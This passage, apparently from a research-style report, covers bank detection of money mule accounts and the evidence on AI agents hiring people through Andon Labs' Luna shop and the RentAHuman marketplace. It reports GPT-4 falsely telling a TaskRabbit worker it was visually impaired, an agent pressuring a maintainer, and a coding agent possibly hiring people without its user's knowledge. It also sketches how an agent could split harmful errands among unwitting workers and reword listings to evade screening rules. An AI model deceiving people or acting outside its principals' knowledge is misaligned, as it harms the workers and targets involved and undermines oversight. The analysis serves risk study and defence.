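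Their survey respondents asked for something in between, such as an anonymous helpline for people who realise afterwards that they did something illegal. Britain already has anonymous reporting through the charity Crimestoppers, but mules have to know about it, and they can't get a bank account reopened by calling anonymously.

Police can identify money mules even when few come forward, because banks report the transfers. An errand for a misaligned AI agent might produce no such report, so police would depend much more on helpers coming forward.

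## How banks find and stop mule accounts

After Ellen's $6,000 reaches Tom, his bank can see that the account has never received a similar payment, that most of the money left the same day, and that Ellen's bank is asking for it back. Banks find mules by comparing an account with its own history and with other accounts, and a recruit can't make either comparison.

### What makes an account look like a mule's

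Two reviews by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and payment firms in the UK, describe the signs of a mule account. *Proceeds of fraud* (2023) covers how firms check new customers and monitor their payments, and *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database* (2025) covers how they investigate and report suspected mules. The table adds an innocent explanation for each sign. The shared household is the FCA's example, and the other explanations are invented.

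| What the bank sees | Why it suggests a mule | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A large payment into a new or dormant account, then similar sums going out | The account is only a stop along the way | Someone sold one car and bought another |
| Deposits close to a year's stated income, soon after the account opened | The customer's earnings can't explain them | An inheritance |
| Money going abroad or out of a cash machine within minutes | The recruiter told the mule to hurry | A worker sends wages to family abroad |
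| Many payments from unrelated people | They may be victims of the same fraud | A student sells old clothes online |
| One device logging in to several customers' accounts | A recruiter may have bought the login details | A household shares a computer |
| Another bank reporting a payment as fraudulent | A victim has complained | A buyer is unhappy with a purchase |

Different recruits leave different signs. A bank might have noticed Simon, who sold the login details of a business account, when the launderer's device logged in to his account and several others. Tom uses his own phone, so his bank can check only his payments, and a single modest fee from an AI agent might not stand out among them.

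An account's age is a limited guide to whether it is a mule account. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a report by the security think tank RUSI, analysed transactions worth £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank, which funded the research, over eight weeks in 2024. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old, so a bank that checked only new accounts would miss most of these mules. The report concludes that criminals seem to prefer established accounts, at least at traditional banks. The percentages alone don't establish this, because we would also need to know the age of the bank's other accounts. If only 10% of all its accounts were less than a year old, new accounts would be about four times as common among mules as among customers in general.

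The FCA also found that some firms focused on payments leaving customers' accounts and had inadequate systems for checking incoming payments. Such a firm might protect Ellen, whose savings are about to go to a stranger, but would probably notice Tom only after he had forwarded the money.

### False alarms

Mules are rare, so even a fairly accurate test flags more innocent people than mules. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to mules. Its test catches 80% of the mules and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

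| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent customers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Only 7.4% of the flagged customers are mules. If the bank froze every flagged account, it would cut off more than twelve innocent people for each mule. Having staff spend 20 minutes on each alert instead would take about 3,600 hours.

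A second test can clear most of the innocent customers. Suppose the bank checks whether the flagged customers' incomes could explain the payments, and this test also catches 80% of the mules it examines but wrongly flags 5% of the innocent customers. That leaves 640 mules and about 500 innocent customers, so more than half of the remaining suspects are mules. However, the two tests together miss 360 of the original 1,000 mules. These figures also depend on the two tests making unrelated mistakes, but someone who has just sold a house could easily fail both.

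The FCA found that some firms don't ask new customers about their salary or turnover, so those firms can't run the second test. It also warns that fixed rules often produce many false alarms and that fraudsters find ways around the rules. Machine-learning systems can adapt, but they need a record of a customer's normal behaviour, which a new customer doesn't have. At some firms, the analysts who handled the alerts were often unsure why the system had raised them.

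### From an alert to a fraud marker

An alert may come from the bank's own monitoring or from another bank whose customer has complained. Some firms use a tool that follows stolen money from account to account through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system. The Payments Association's *New Anti-Money Laundering technology sees UK fraud rings frozen* describes a case that began with one victim's report. The bank traced the payment and found a mule account four steps along the chain. Most of the money from that account went to another suspicious account at the same bank, and investigators uncovered a ring of more than 70 accounts.

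This is a success story from a trade association, and banks often don't look that far along the chain. The FCA found that most firms investigated alerts about accounts that received money directly from a victim, but were less responsive to alerts about accounts further along. Tom's bank would therefore be more likely to investigate him than Carla's would be to investigate her, even though she is closer to the thief.

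The bank has very little time to stop the money from leaving. Of every £100 that reached the mule accounts in the Lloyds data, nearly £28 left within 15 minutes and another £25 within an hour. Less than £15 remained after a day. The typical mule could be somewhat slower, because Westmore and Owen could study only mules the bank had identified, and mules who move money slowly may be harder to identify. Stopping bank transfers wouldn't be enough. Faster Payments made up 57% of the payments out, but debit card spending accounted for nearly a fifth and cash withdrawals for a tenth.

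Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, collected data from 23 banks and payment firms. Some had started delaying suspicious payments or freezing accounts to stop money from moving on, but firms reported these measures less often than other new controls.

During a hold, the bank can ask the customer what the money is for. Florêncio and Herley described a written version of this question in 2010, when the American bank Chase required customers making an irreversible transfer to sign a form stating that they were not forwarding money for a third party. Tom might recognise his job in the form's wording even if he had ignored every general warning about fraud.

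The bank can also ask the sender's bank whether the sender recognises the payment. Florêncio and Herley considered this the best precaution, because a victim might otherwise take weeks or months to notice the theft. But it depends on a prompt reply, and firms told the FCA that the sender's firm sometimes answered late or not at all.

A bank that decides a customer is a mule usually closes the account. It may also send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency and add a fraud marker to the National Fraud Database, which the non-profit Cifas runs for its members. A marker requires evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. A bank can therefore close an unwitting mule's account but should not add a marker.

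The firms that the FCA reviewed assessed applicants with a fraud marker individually rather than rejecting them automatically. Even so, the former mules whom Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed said that account closures and fraud markers made it harder to find work and housing. They had typically been mules for less than a month.

A marker also protects other banks only if they check for it. According to the FCA, only one of the firms it reviewed checked existing customers against the database in real time. Most of the others missed markers that other firms added after the customer joined, in one case for more than two years.

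Between January 2022 and September 2023, 25 firms removed 194,084 mules as customers but reported only 37% of them to the database. We can't assume that the other 63% were unwitting. One firm reported 6% of its mules and others reported more than 66%, and the gap probably reflects company policy more than what customers knew. Some firms never reported mules in certain age groups or cases below a certain value.

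The FCA examined a sample of unreported mules and judged that nearly a third met the standard for a marker. If the same share of all unreported mules did, nearly 60% of the total knew or suspected that the money was criminal, and at most a little over 40% were unwitting. The estimate is rough because the FCA did not choose its sample for this purpose and banks can misjudge what a customer knew. But it draws on bank investigations as well as what mules said about themselves, and it falls within the range from the Dutch police interviews.

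### How many mule accounts banks find

No official count covers every suspected mule account in the UK. The 2022 figure of over 39,000 includes only accounts that firms reported to the National Fraud Database. The 25 firms in the FCA's data removed about 111,000 mules a year and reported 37% of them, or about 41,000, which is consistent with the database figure. Banks therefore seem to find nearly three times as many mules as they report.

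Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 muling cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than in the same period of 2025. People under 30 accounted for 57% of them.

The increase probably exaggerates the growth in muling. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of it to better detection and a new reporting category. Cifas introduced the category in 2025 and recorded over 22,000 cases that year. If both counts cover the same kind of case, firms reported about 7,700 in the first half of 2025 and about 14,000 in the second, so the number has not risen since.

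Lloyds's *Money mule cases jump as young account holders targeted* reports that the bank identified more than 160,000 mule accounts in six years and stopped over £114 million from reaching fraudsters. That is about £700 per account, which suggests that the sums were often small or that much of the money had already left the accounts.

### Whether mules are still in short supply

Criminals have to replace the accounts that banks close. How easily they can do so matters for Florêncio and Herley's argument that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits online bank fraud.

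The argument depends on banks being able to reverse a stolen transfer until a mule passes the money on. As evidence that banks did this, Florêncio and Herley cite five thefts from American organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs documented. Thieves took about $5 million, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

Florêncio and Herley then compare the number of stolen passwords with the number of mules. Researchers studying Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them received only one transfer. Criminals would therefore need roughly 300,000 new mules a year to use the passwords from this one network.

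In an invented example, thieves have 300,000 stolen passwords but only 10,000 mules, each of whom can forward one payment of $9,000, so the thieves can move $90 million. Better security that halves the number of stolen passwords doesn't change that total, but halving the number of mules cuts it to $45 million.

A recruiter can't easily solve the problem by sending more money through each mule. Large or frequent payments make it obvious to the bank that money is only passing through the account, and Florêncio and Herley point out that a mule who receives a very large sum may decide to keep it.

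Krebs disagreed about who loses the money, arguing that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses, as the blogger jabenninghoff reported in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012). Florêncio and Herley had acknowledged that Regulation E does not protect businesses. The objection also does not affect the argument about mule scarcity, since a thief who robs a company still needs mules.

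Instant payments are a bigger problem for the argument. Faster Payments can move up to £1 million between UK accounts almost immediately. Frontier Economics found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in cases that qualified for a refund under the current British rule, compared with about 80% in Krebs's five cases. The gap is large, although five well-documented thefts from organisations are a poor sample and the British cases involve a different kind of fraud. If money is out of reach within an hour, a mule can forward several payments before anyone freezes the account. Thieves may then need fewer mules for the same amount of fraud, unless they send each payment through a longer chain of accounts.

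Criminals also rely less on passwords. In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the victim to make the transfer. This takes much more effort than collecting passwords from infected computers, so victims who can be persuaded may now be scarce as well.

Criminals don't need a mule if the victim buys cryptocurrency through an account in her own name and sends it to them. Frontier Economics estimates that payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in such scams rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The estimate extrapolates from 13 firms, and some of the increase probably reflects the general growth of cryptocurrency.

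The number of accounts that banks close also makes a severe shortage of mules less plausible. The 25 firms in the FCA's data removed more than 9,000 mules a month, yet large-scale fraud continued, so criminals must have replaced many of them. Most bank fraud still needs mule accounts, but their supply alone probably doesn't limit how much fraud takes place in Britain today.

### Making the mule's bank pay

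Florêncio and Herley expected banks to look for mules because a mule who can't repay the money leaves a bank with a bad debt. In British authorised payment scams, this incentive was weak because the mule's bank generally did not have to refund the victim. In October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring payment firms to refund most victims of these scams, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

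For example, if a caller tricks a woman in Leeds into sending £6,000 to a mule, her bank normally has to refund her within five business days, and the mule's bank pays £3,000 of that. Her bank may deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can also refuse if she was not careful enough, unless she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself. The rule excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Thefts like Ellen's, where the thief makes the transfer himself, fall under separate rules on unauthorised payments.

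The PSR (2026) reports that victims recovered £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. Frontier Economics gives a lower rate of 65% because it also counts losses that the rule doesn't cover. By its measure, the rate was 54% before the rule.

The rule also seems to have made banks look harder for mules. Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised payment scams through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. One firm said the rule was the main reason for its investment, which included closer monitoring of incoming payments and a system for holding risky ones.

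We would expect this pattern if the rule worked, since the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose. But firms with unusually high fraud in one period often improve in the next anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. The 21% figure also includes only scams that victims reported within six months, so it misses many investment scams. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded an increase in claims in 2025, but it counts claims when firms close them, so its figures include many older scams.

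The rule could also tempt customers to make the false fraud claims that Florêncio and Herley described, because it offers refunds on payments that are often irreversible in practice. But firms rejected only 0.5% of claims, by value, as invented. The true share of invented claims may be higher, since some firms told Frontier Economics that they suspected more cases than they could prove.

Some criminals may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international payment scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, to £60 million. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. Firms also spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration. After allowing for these costs and for scams that victims have yet to report, Frontier Economics estimates the net effect at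 between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. It considers a gain more likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

Some people Frontier Economics interviewed objected that the rule makes payment firms responsible for fraud that often begins on online platforms. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms criminals use to reach victims, but that data may not show where recruiters find mules.

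## AI systems that have already hired people

In 2023, during a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, solved a CAPTCHA for the model. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers helped the model carry out the task, and OpenAI described the test in its system card for GPT-4. People don't always go along with such requests. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had pressed a software maintainer, who refused.

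By 2026, AI agents were also offering strangers ordinary paid work. Most of the evidence comes from a shop in San Francisco, where an agent recruited the staff through normal job sites, and from RentAHuman, a website built for AI agents to hire people.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs is a startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. In 2026 it took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed the shop to an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna received a $100,000 budget, a corporate credit card, internet access, and instructions to open a store and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April.

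Luna could order stock and set prices, but it couldn't assemble furniture or serve a customer. *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the agent took five minutes to create profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and post a job description. About a hundred people applied. Luna invited 20 of them to interviews over Google Meet, where it kept its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It turned down physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience.

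Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Pirate Wires (2026), which sent someone to the shop in August, reports three employees by then, including a part-timer who had been there from the start.

Some fake employers also interview applicants without appearing on camera, though they use live chat. Luna's calls suggest that an AI agent could conduct such interviews by voice, and that some applicants aren't deterred by a manager who keeps the camera off and talks a lot.

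Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see a face because the camera was off, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Vedomosti reports that many applicants believed to the end that they were talking to a person. This is the least certain claim about the interviews, because the newspaper gives no number and applicants who suspected an AI might have been too polite to ask. The number of people who withdrew once they learned that Luna was an AI would be a better measure.

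The applicant who mentioned the camera got a truthful answer, unlike the TaskRabbit worker three years earlier. That is reassuring about Luna, but it is little evidence of how an agent would answer if its operator had told it to lie. Asking also helps only people who think to ask. Josh, the British mule who sent his passport to a company that never interviewed him, probably would not have asked.

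### A real employer behind the agent

Luna's job offers were believable partly because they were true. The shop existed, and the work matched the advertisement. Andon Labs formally employed the staff, with guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. An applicant who looked up the employer would have found a real company with a real lease, and would not have been harmed later by trusting it.

The shop therefore shows that an AI agent can recruit people, but not that it can hide a crime from them. Luna never had to explain why a customer's money should pass through an employee's personal account, or keep an employee from mentioning the job to a bank. We also can't use the shop's hundred applicants to estimate how many people would accept a suspicious job, because this one gave them no reason for suspicion, except perhaps that its manager was an AI.

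Andon Labs also supplied everything that an AI agent can't get for itself. It signed the lease and the employment contracts, and it provided the card. This help was incomplete at the company's second business, a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune, an agent named Mona advertised for a barista there, screened the applications, held telephone interviews and made offers without a person stepping in. But Vedomosti reports that many of the firms Mona dealt with asked for BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and log in to services. Mona couldn't get one, and it ended up with a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract instead of looking for the cheapest supplier.

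Identity checks obstructed Mona when it dealt with companies, as they obstruct a thief with a stolen password, but apparently not when it hired people. A barista applying for a job rarely asks the manager for identification, and no jobs website appears to have stopped either agent from advertising.

### How much the agents did alone

A separate system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then intervene through the messaging service Slack. One employee, Leah Stamm, was Luna's main human contact.

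*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices and staff schedules, most without human input. According to the post, Luna consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence because it is the agent's own account and a response to sceptics. Luna's mistakes are somewhat better evidence. SFist (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for the opening day, which an attentive human supervisor would probably have noticed.

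Luna also hired people for single jobs. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* mentions a muralist who painted its logo, and News Anyway mentions the installation of a security system. These short jobs resemble an errand for a misaligned agent more closely than the shop positions do, because someone hired for a single task has little reason to ask about anything else, while a shop assistant has months to learn who the manager is and what the business does.

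### How well the agents chose and managed people

In August 2026, Andon Labs published the post "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", which received wide attention because Luna had recommended dismissing an employee. TIME reported the story the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

Less of the coverage dealt with hiring. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), on a Chinese business news site, describes an applicant whom Luna was inclined to hire despite a muddled CV and a missed interview. Andon Labs then ran 21 simulations with different AI models, and in about two-thirds of them the model treated the muddled CV as a sign of long experience.

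Twenty-one runs on one CV are too few to rank the models. To show that AI models are unusually gullible, Andon Labs would also need to give the CV to human managers, who sometimes make the same mistake. But the result fits what the agents did in practice. Mona offered one barista a higher wage than the barista had asked for, and agreed when others, before their first day, emailed to ask for a raise.

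Paying more could help an AI agent recruit people. Christin and colleagues found that higher pay attracted more people to a risky task, and more cautious ones. But a wage far above the normal rate is one of the best-known signs of a fake job, so an agent that overpaid by enough would look like a fraudster even if its errand were harmless.

The agents were also lenient with the people they had hired. Huxiu reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off. One employee in San Francisco asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation, then changed their mind because nobody could cover the shift. Luna insisted that the employee go, and the shop stayed closed that day. Another employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna approved this too, although Huxiu says local law forbids working seven days in a row, and the researchers had to intervene.

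In that last case, an AI agent arranged something unlawful with an employee's full agreement, though neither was trying to do anything wrong. A worker who takes instructions from an agent may therefore need to check whether they are legal even when no criminal is behind them.

The dismissal shows the same leniency. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* sets out the steps:

- Luna wrote a staff handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
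- The agent then lost track of the handbook. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna excused each occasion as it came.
- Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Having found it, Luna proposed a verbal warning.
- Andon Labs replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna then recommended parting ways.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the AI agent Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. In Profile.ru's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, admits that the company had asked Luna a leading question about whether the employee was right for the job. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs called the dismissal a single event and said it had to remind the agent to act.

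The accounts conflict on some details. The Next Web writes that Luna had been issuing warnings for months, but Huxiu reports that staff arrived late 27 times and received no formal warning. Mint says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs evidently changed the model during the experiment, since Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July. That month, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

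A mule recruiter needs much tighter control than this, because Tom could keep the money or forward it too late. An agent that forgets its own rules within weeks would lose a lot of money to dishonest or slow mules.

But Luna could be strict. When the only employee on duty sent a message about leaving the shop, it answered "STOP, please do not leave", told the employee to turn around and asked for an immediate reply. It then used the door camera to confirm that the shop was empty. A human mule handler might do each of these things. Treating Luna's leniency as a habit of particular models in a particular job is probably safer than treating it as a limit on what an AI recruiter could do. According to Profile.ru's retelling, Petersson told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless in pursuing their goals.

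The staff stayed even though they knew their manager was an AI. One told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had. Another, Felix Carson, disliked working for an AI but said he was there because he needed a job. Money mules often give the same reason, though Carson's job was lawful and he could see exactly what he was doing.

### A marketplace where software can hire people

Luna used websites meant for human employers, but RentAHuman, a task marketplace that launched in February 2026, is meant for AI agents hiring people. As on older marketplaces, a requester posts a job and strangers apply to do it for pay. Workers fill in a profile with their skills, location, hourly rate and a cryptocurrency wallet. Within two weeks of launch, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries.

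For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Many listings sought more than one worker, and together they offered 12,049 places.

They then traced how each listing had reached the site. A requester can post through the website. A program can instead post through an API, an interface that lets software send requests directly, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. RentAHuman's server gives each account an identifier whose first part depends on which route the poster used. Because the server assigns it, a poster can't simply choose a different one.

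| Route | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP | 47 | 15.5% |

At least 99 listings, or about a third, came through routes meant for software. The true number could be higher, because a program that operates a web browser looks like a person using the website.

A person may have thought of a job that software posted. Someone can write 20 job descriptions, then use a short program to post them all. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and look for further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Several accounts reused nearly identical titles. Some listings told workers to send their results to a web address where a program could collect them. These signs are good evidence that software handled the posting, but they don't show who thought of the tasks. The account names don't show this either,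 because anyone can type "Claude" or "User", the names the busiest account used at different times.

One sign of automation also suggests that the system did not work very well. Some listings told workers to submit results to 127.0.0.1, an address that always refers to the computer using it, so workers who followed the instruction would have sent the results to themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as evidence of a closed loop between a program and its human helpers, but it is at least as much evidence that nobody read the listings before they were posted.

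The best candidates for tasks that an AI chose are odd rather than sinister. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programming tool, so a coding assistant may have hired people to do part of its own work without the programmer knowing. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design, explaining "I need a body," and 31 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that humans controlled the MCP accounts, and some of these posts were probably jokes or demonstrations, since they appeared in the weeks after a much-publicised launch.

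### Six kinds of abuse

Two coders independently read all 303 listings and marked those that looked harmful. Mehta and Deshkumar sort these into six classes.

| Class | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for another person | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under someone else's profile |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
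| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow a page, with places for 500 people |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link and pass its identity check |

Some of these are plainly dishonest. The person who went to interviews under a false profile was also supposed to do the job afterwards and keep quiet about it. The referral listings are close to muling, since the requester pays for a real person who can pass an identity check, which software can't provide. All five referral listings came through software routes.

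The largest class is the most doubtful. Seven of its 12 listings asked people to phone an organisation and report what they learned. Such calls could tell a thief when a building is empty, but people also make them for ordinary reasons, such as borrowing a library book. Another listing asked for photographs of a glacier with the location attached. In another, an MCP account named "Clawdia" asked someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. One listing is more worrying because it asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.

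This difficulty is not just a fault in the study. The coders had the same information as the workers, which was the task and the pay. If they label every errand with a possible harmful use as reconnaissance, they will include many innocent ones, but if they wait for a sign of bad intent in the text, they will miss requesters who are careful not to give one.

Most of the harmful listings offered less than the $25 per worker that Mehta and Deshkumar give as the median cost of abuse. Their figure is the median for all listings on the site, excluding two jokes that offered about a million dollars. In the four classes that contain 30 of the 35 harmful listings, the median was $13 or less.

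The site's record also looks less alarming beside older marketplaces. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 that classed about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, as abusive. On RentAHuman, the share was between 12% and 17%, depending on which of the study's totals is right. The definitions differ, so this doesn't show that AI agents are better employers. But people were already posting many dishonest jobs on Freelancer.com before AI agents existed.

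### An offer of $150 for a financial account

The listing that most resembles a mule recruiter's advertisement offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar call it textbook money mule recruitment.

They are probably right, since the former mule Simon sold a business account in much the same way. The price is also within the range that Kingston and colleagues report, although their figures are per transaction, not per account. But the description doesn't mention moving money. Someone might also buy verified accounts to collect sign-up bonuses, which would be dishonest but wouldn't make the seller a mule.

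Whether an AI agent posted this offer matters a great deal, but Mehta and Deshkumar do not say whether it came through the website or the API. They attribute it to the poster who wanted email accounts in bulk, and the email listing they reproduce came through the website. The most likely source is therefore a person recruiting through the website, although Mehta and Deshkumar also mention account fraud posted through the API.

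The 35 applications are hard to interpret. The median listing on the site received 29, so this offer drew about as many applicants as a typical one despite paying six times the median. The request for a financial account may have put some workers off. Or people on the site may apply for everything and read the details later, in which case the number of applications isn't evidence about their judgement.

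### Figures that disagree

Several of the study's numbers contradict each other, and Mehta and Deshkumar don't appear to have published a corrected version.

| | In one place | In another | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 | 29,953 | 29,953 |
| Harmful listings | 35 | 51 | Unclear |
| Filled | 97.4% of listings | 0.8% of places | About 1% to 2% of places |

The first conflict is probably a slip. The smaller total equals the sum of the applications for the three routes and matches the reported rate of 5.3 applications per 100 views.

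The 97.4% comes from dividing 295 by the 303 listings. But 295 seems to be the number of workers who got a place, not the number of listings that found someone, and 295 is 2.4% of the 12,049 places. A separate table gives 0.8%, but by either figure very few people had been hired.

The most serious problem is that the study's counts of harmful listings don't match. The six classes contain 35 listings in total, or slightly fewer because two listings belong to more than one class. Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 harmful listings when they test their screening rules, so at least 16 have no class. They don't explain what those listings were.

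The measure of agreement between the coders is also wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar report 0.86 for Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. But they also report that the coders disagreed on 24 of the 303 listings. With that many disagreements, kappa can't be higher than about 0.84, and if around 50 listings were harmful it would be about 0.7. That is still reasonable agreement, so this error matters less than the missing 16 listings.

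These conflicts don't affect the count of 99 listings from software, but they do mean that we can't use the study to determine precisely how common abuse was, and that it is better evidence about who applies for such work than about who does it. Viewers applied more often than users clicked on the Dutch decoy advertisements, but the viewers had come to the site to look for work. Even if every application came from a different person, fewer than 6% of the registered workers applied for any of these listings. One listing received 7,815 applications, about a quarter of the total.

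One of the researchers also applied for a job, which required him to follow an Instagram page and send a screenshot as proof. He did both, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters do this systematically, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed show no worker hired. Requesters may also have closed listings they no longer needed. If the researchers are right, the site's hiring figures leave out some people who carried out tasks.

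### What the workers could see

RentAHuman's field for the type of requester is set to "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including, according to Mehta and Deshkumar, every one that came through software. Workers therefore couldn't use it to tell a person from a program. But they had chosen to join a site called RentAHuman, so few would have been shocked to learn that an AI agent was paying them. Luna's applicants came through Indeed and similar sites, where they had no such hint that the employer might be an AI.

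RentAHuman's workers are a poor sample of the public because they have already accepted the idea of working for an AI, and perhaps look forward to it. They also have less reason than other people to treat a strange request as a warning, since the site is known for strange requests.

The instructions can be very exact, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that this may give workers a claim to be employees. But the instructions don't include the purpose of the task. A worker who phones a library learns the number to call and the question to ask, but not why the requester wants the answer. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a hypothetical attack that a requester could build from such tasks, in which one worker opens accounts, another uses them, and neither knows about the other. This has the same structure as the chain from Tom to Carla, except that a single program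 could give all the instructions.

### Seven rules for screening listings

Mehta and Deshkumar found little sign that anyone was moderating the site. Listings that openly asked for 100 new accounts with a shared password stayed up until they expired or closed. The researchers wrote seven simple rules, based on keywords and thresholds, and checked which listings each would have flagged.

| The rule looks for | Listings flagged |
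|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 |
| Requests for login codes | 1 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 |
| Paid following on social media | 5 |

Together the rules flagged 52 listings, some of which broke more than one rule. The coders judged 51 of the 52 harmful and one innocent. At face value, the rules did far better than the warning signs that Zhou and colleagues tested.

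The result is too good to rely on. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings, so they already knew what the rules had to catch. They argue that this order prevents circularity, but it only helps keep the rules from influencing the labels. Even then, some influence remained, because the coders reconsidered two borderline listings after the rules had flagged them and decided that both were harmful. The researchers also left obvious spam and test posts out of the count of false alarms. A fair test would use listings from a later month that nobody had seen when writing the rules.

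The 16 missing listings are a problem here too, because the rule about many places at low pay supposedly caught 34 harmful listings, almost as many as all six classes contain. It is also hard to see which rule would flag a request to phone a library, unless the address for submitting results counts as contact outside the site.

Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful requester could get around the rules by rewording a request, keeping messages on the site or splitting one large listing into several small ones. An AI agent could do all of this in seconds. The invented advertisement that Tom answered would pass unchanged. It offers one position as a payments agent at a believable wage, and it doesn't require him to open an account because he already has one.

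Rules based on the requester instead of the text might work better. The researchers suggest limiting how many listings one account can post, requiring a person to approve risky ones, and showing workers whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP. RentAHuman already records how each listing arrived, so it could show workers this immediately. A worker in Barcelona would then know that the request for the soft drink came from software, but not the reason for it.

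## What the mule record predicts for AI hiring

Most people who ask a stranger to run an errand without saying why mean no harm. Mule recruiters are the best-documented exception. The argument from money mules to AI agents has three premises:

- a recruiter can describe a job plausibly without revealing its purpose;
- some people will take the job without finding out the purpose;
- the job itself seldom reveals it, so the work usually goes on until somebody other than the worker notices.

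If the patterns in money mule recruitment hold for AI agents, an agent with a harmful aim could hire unwitting helpers through ordinary listings, and safeguards that rely on the helpers' judgement would often fail.

### Testing the premises

A recruiter can hide the purpose of a job more easily when the job involves no money. Tom's manager had to explain why a company's payments should pass through a private account, but an agent needs no such explanation to request a photograph of a doorway. A commentary in JURIST describes how someone could learn a person's daily routine through such tasks. One worker confirms when the person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third notes which car is parked outside at night. Each reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and whoever instructed it can put the facts together.

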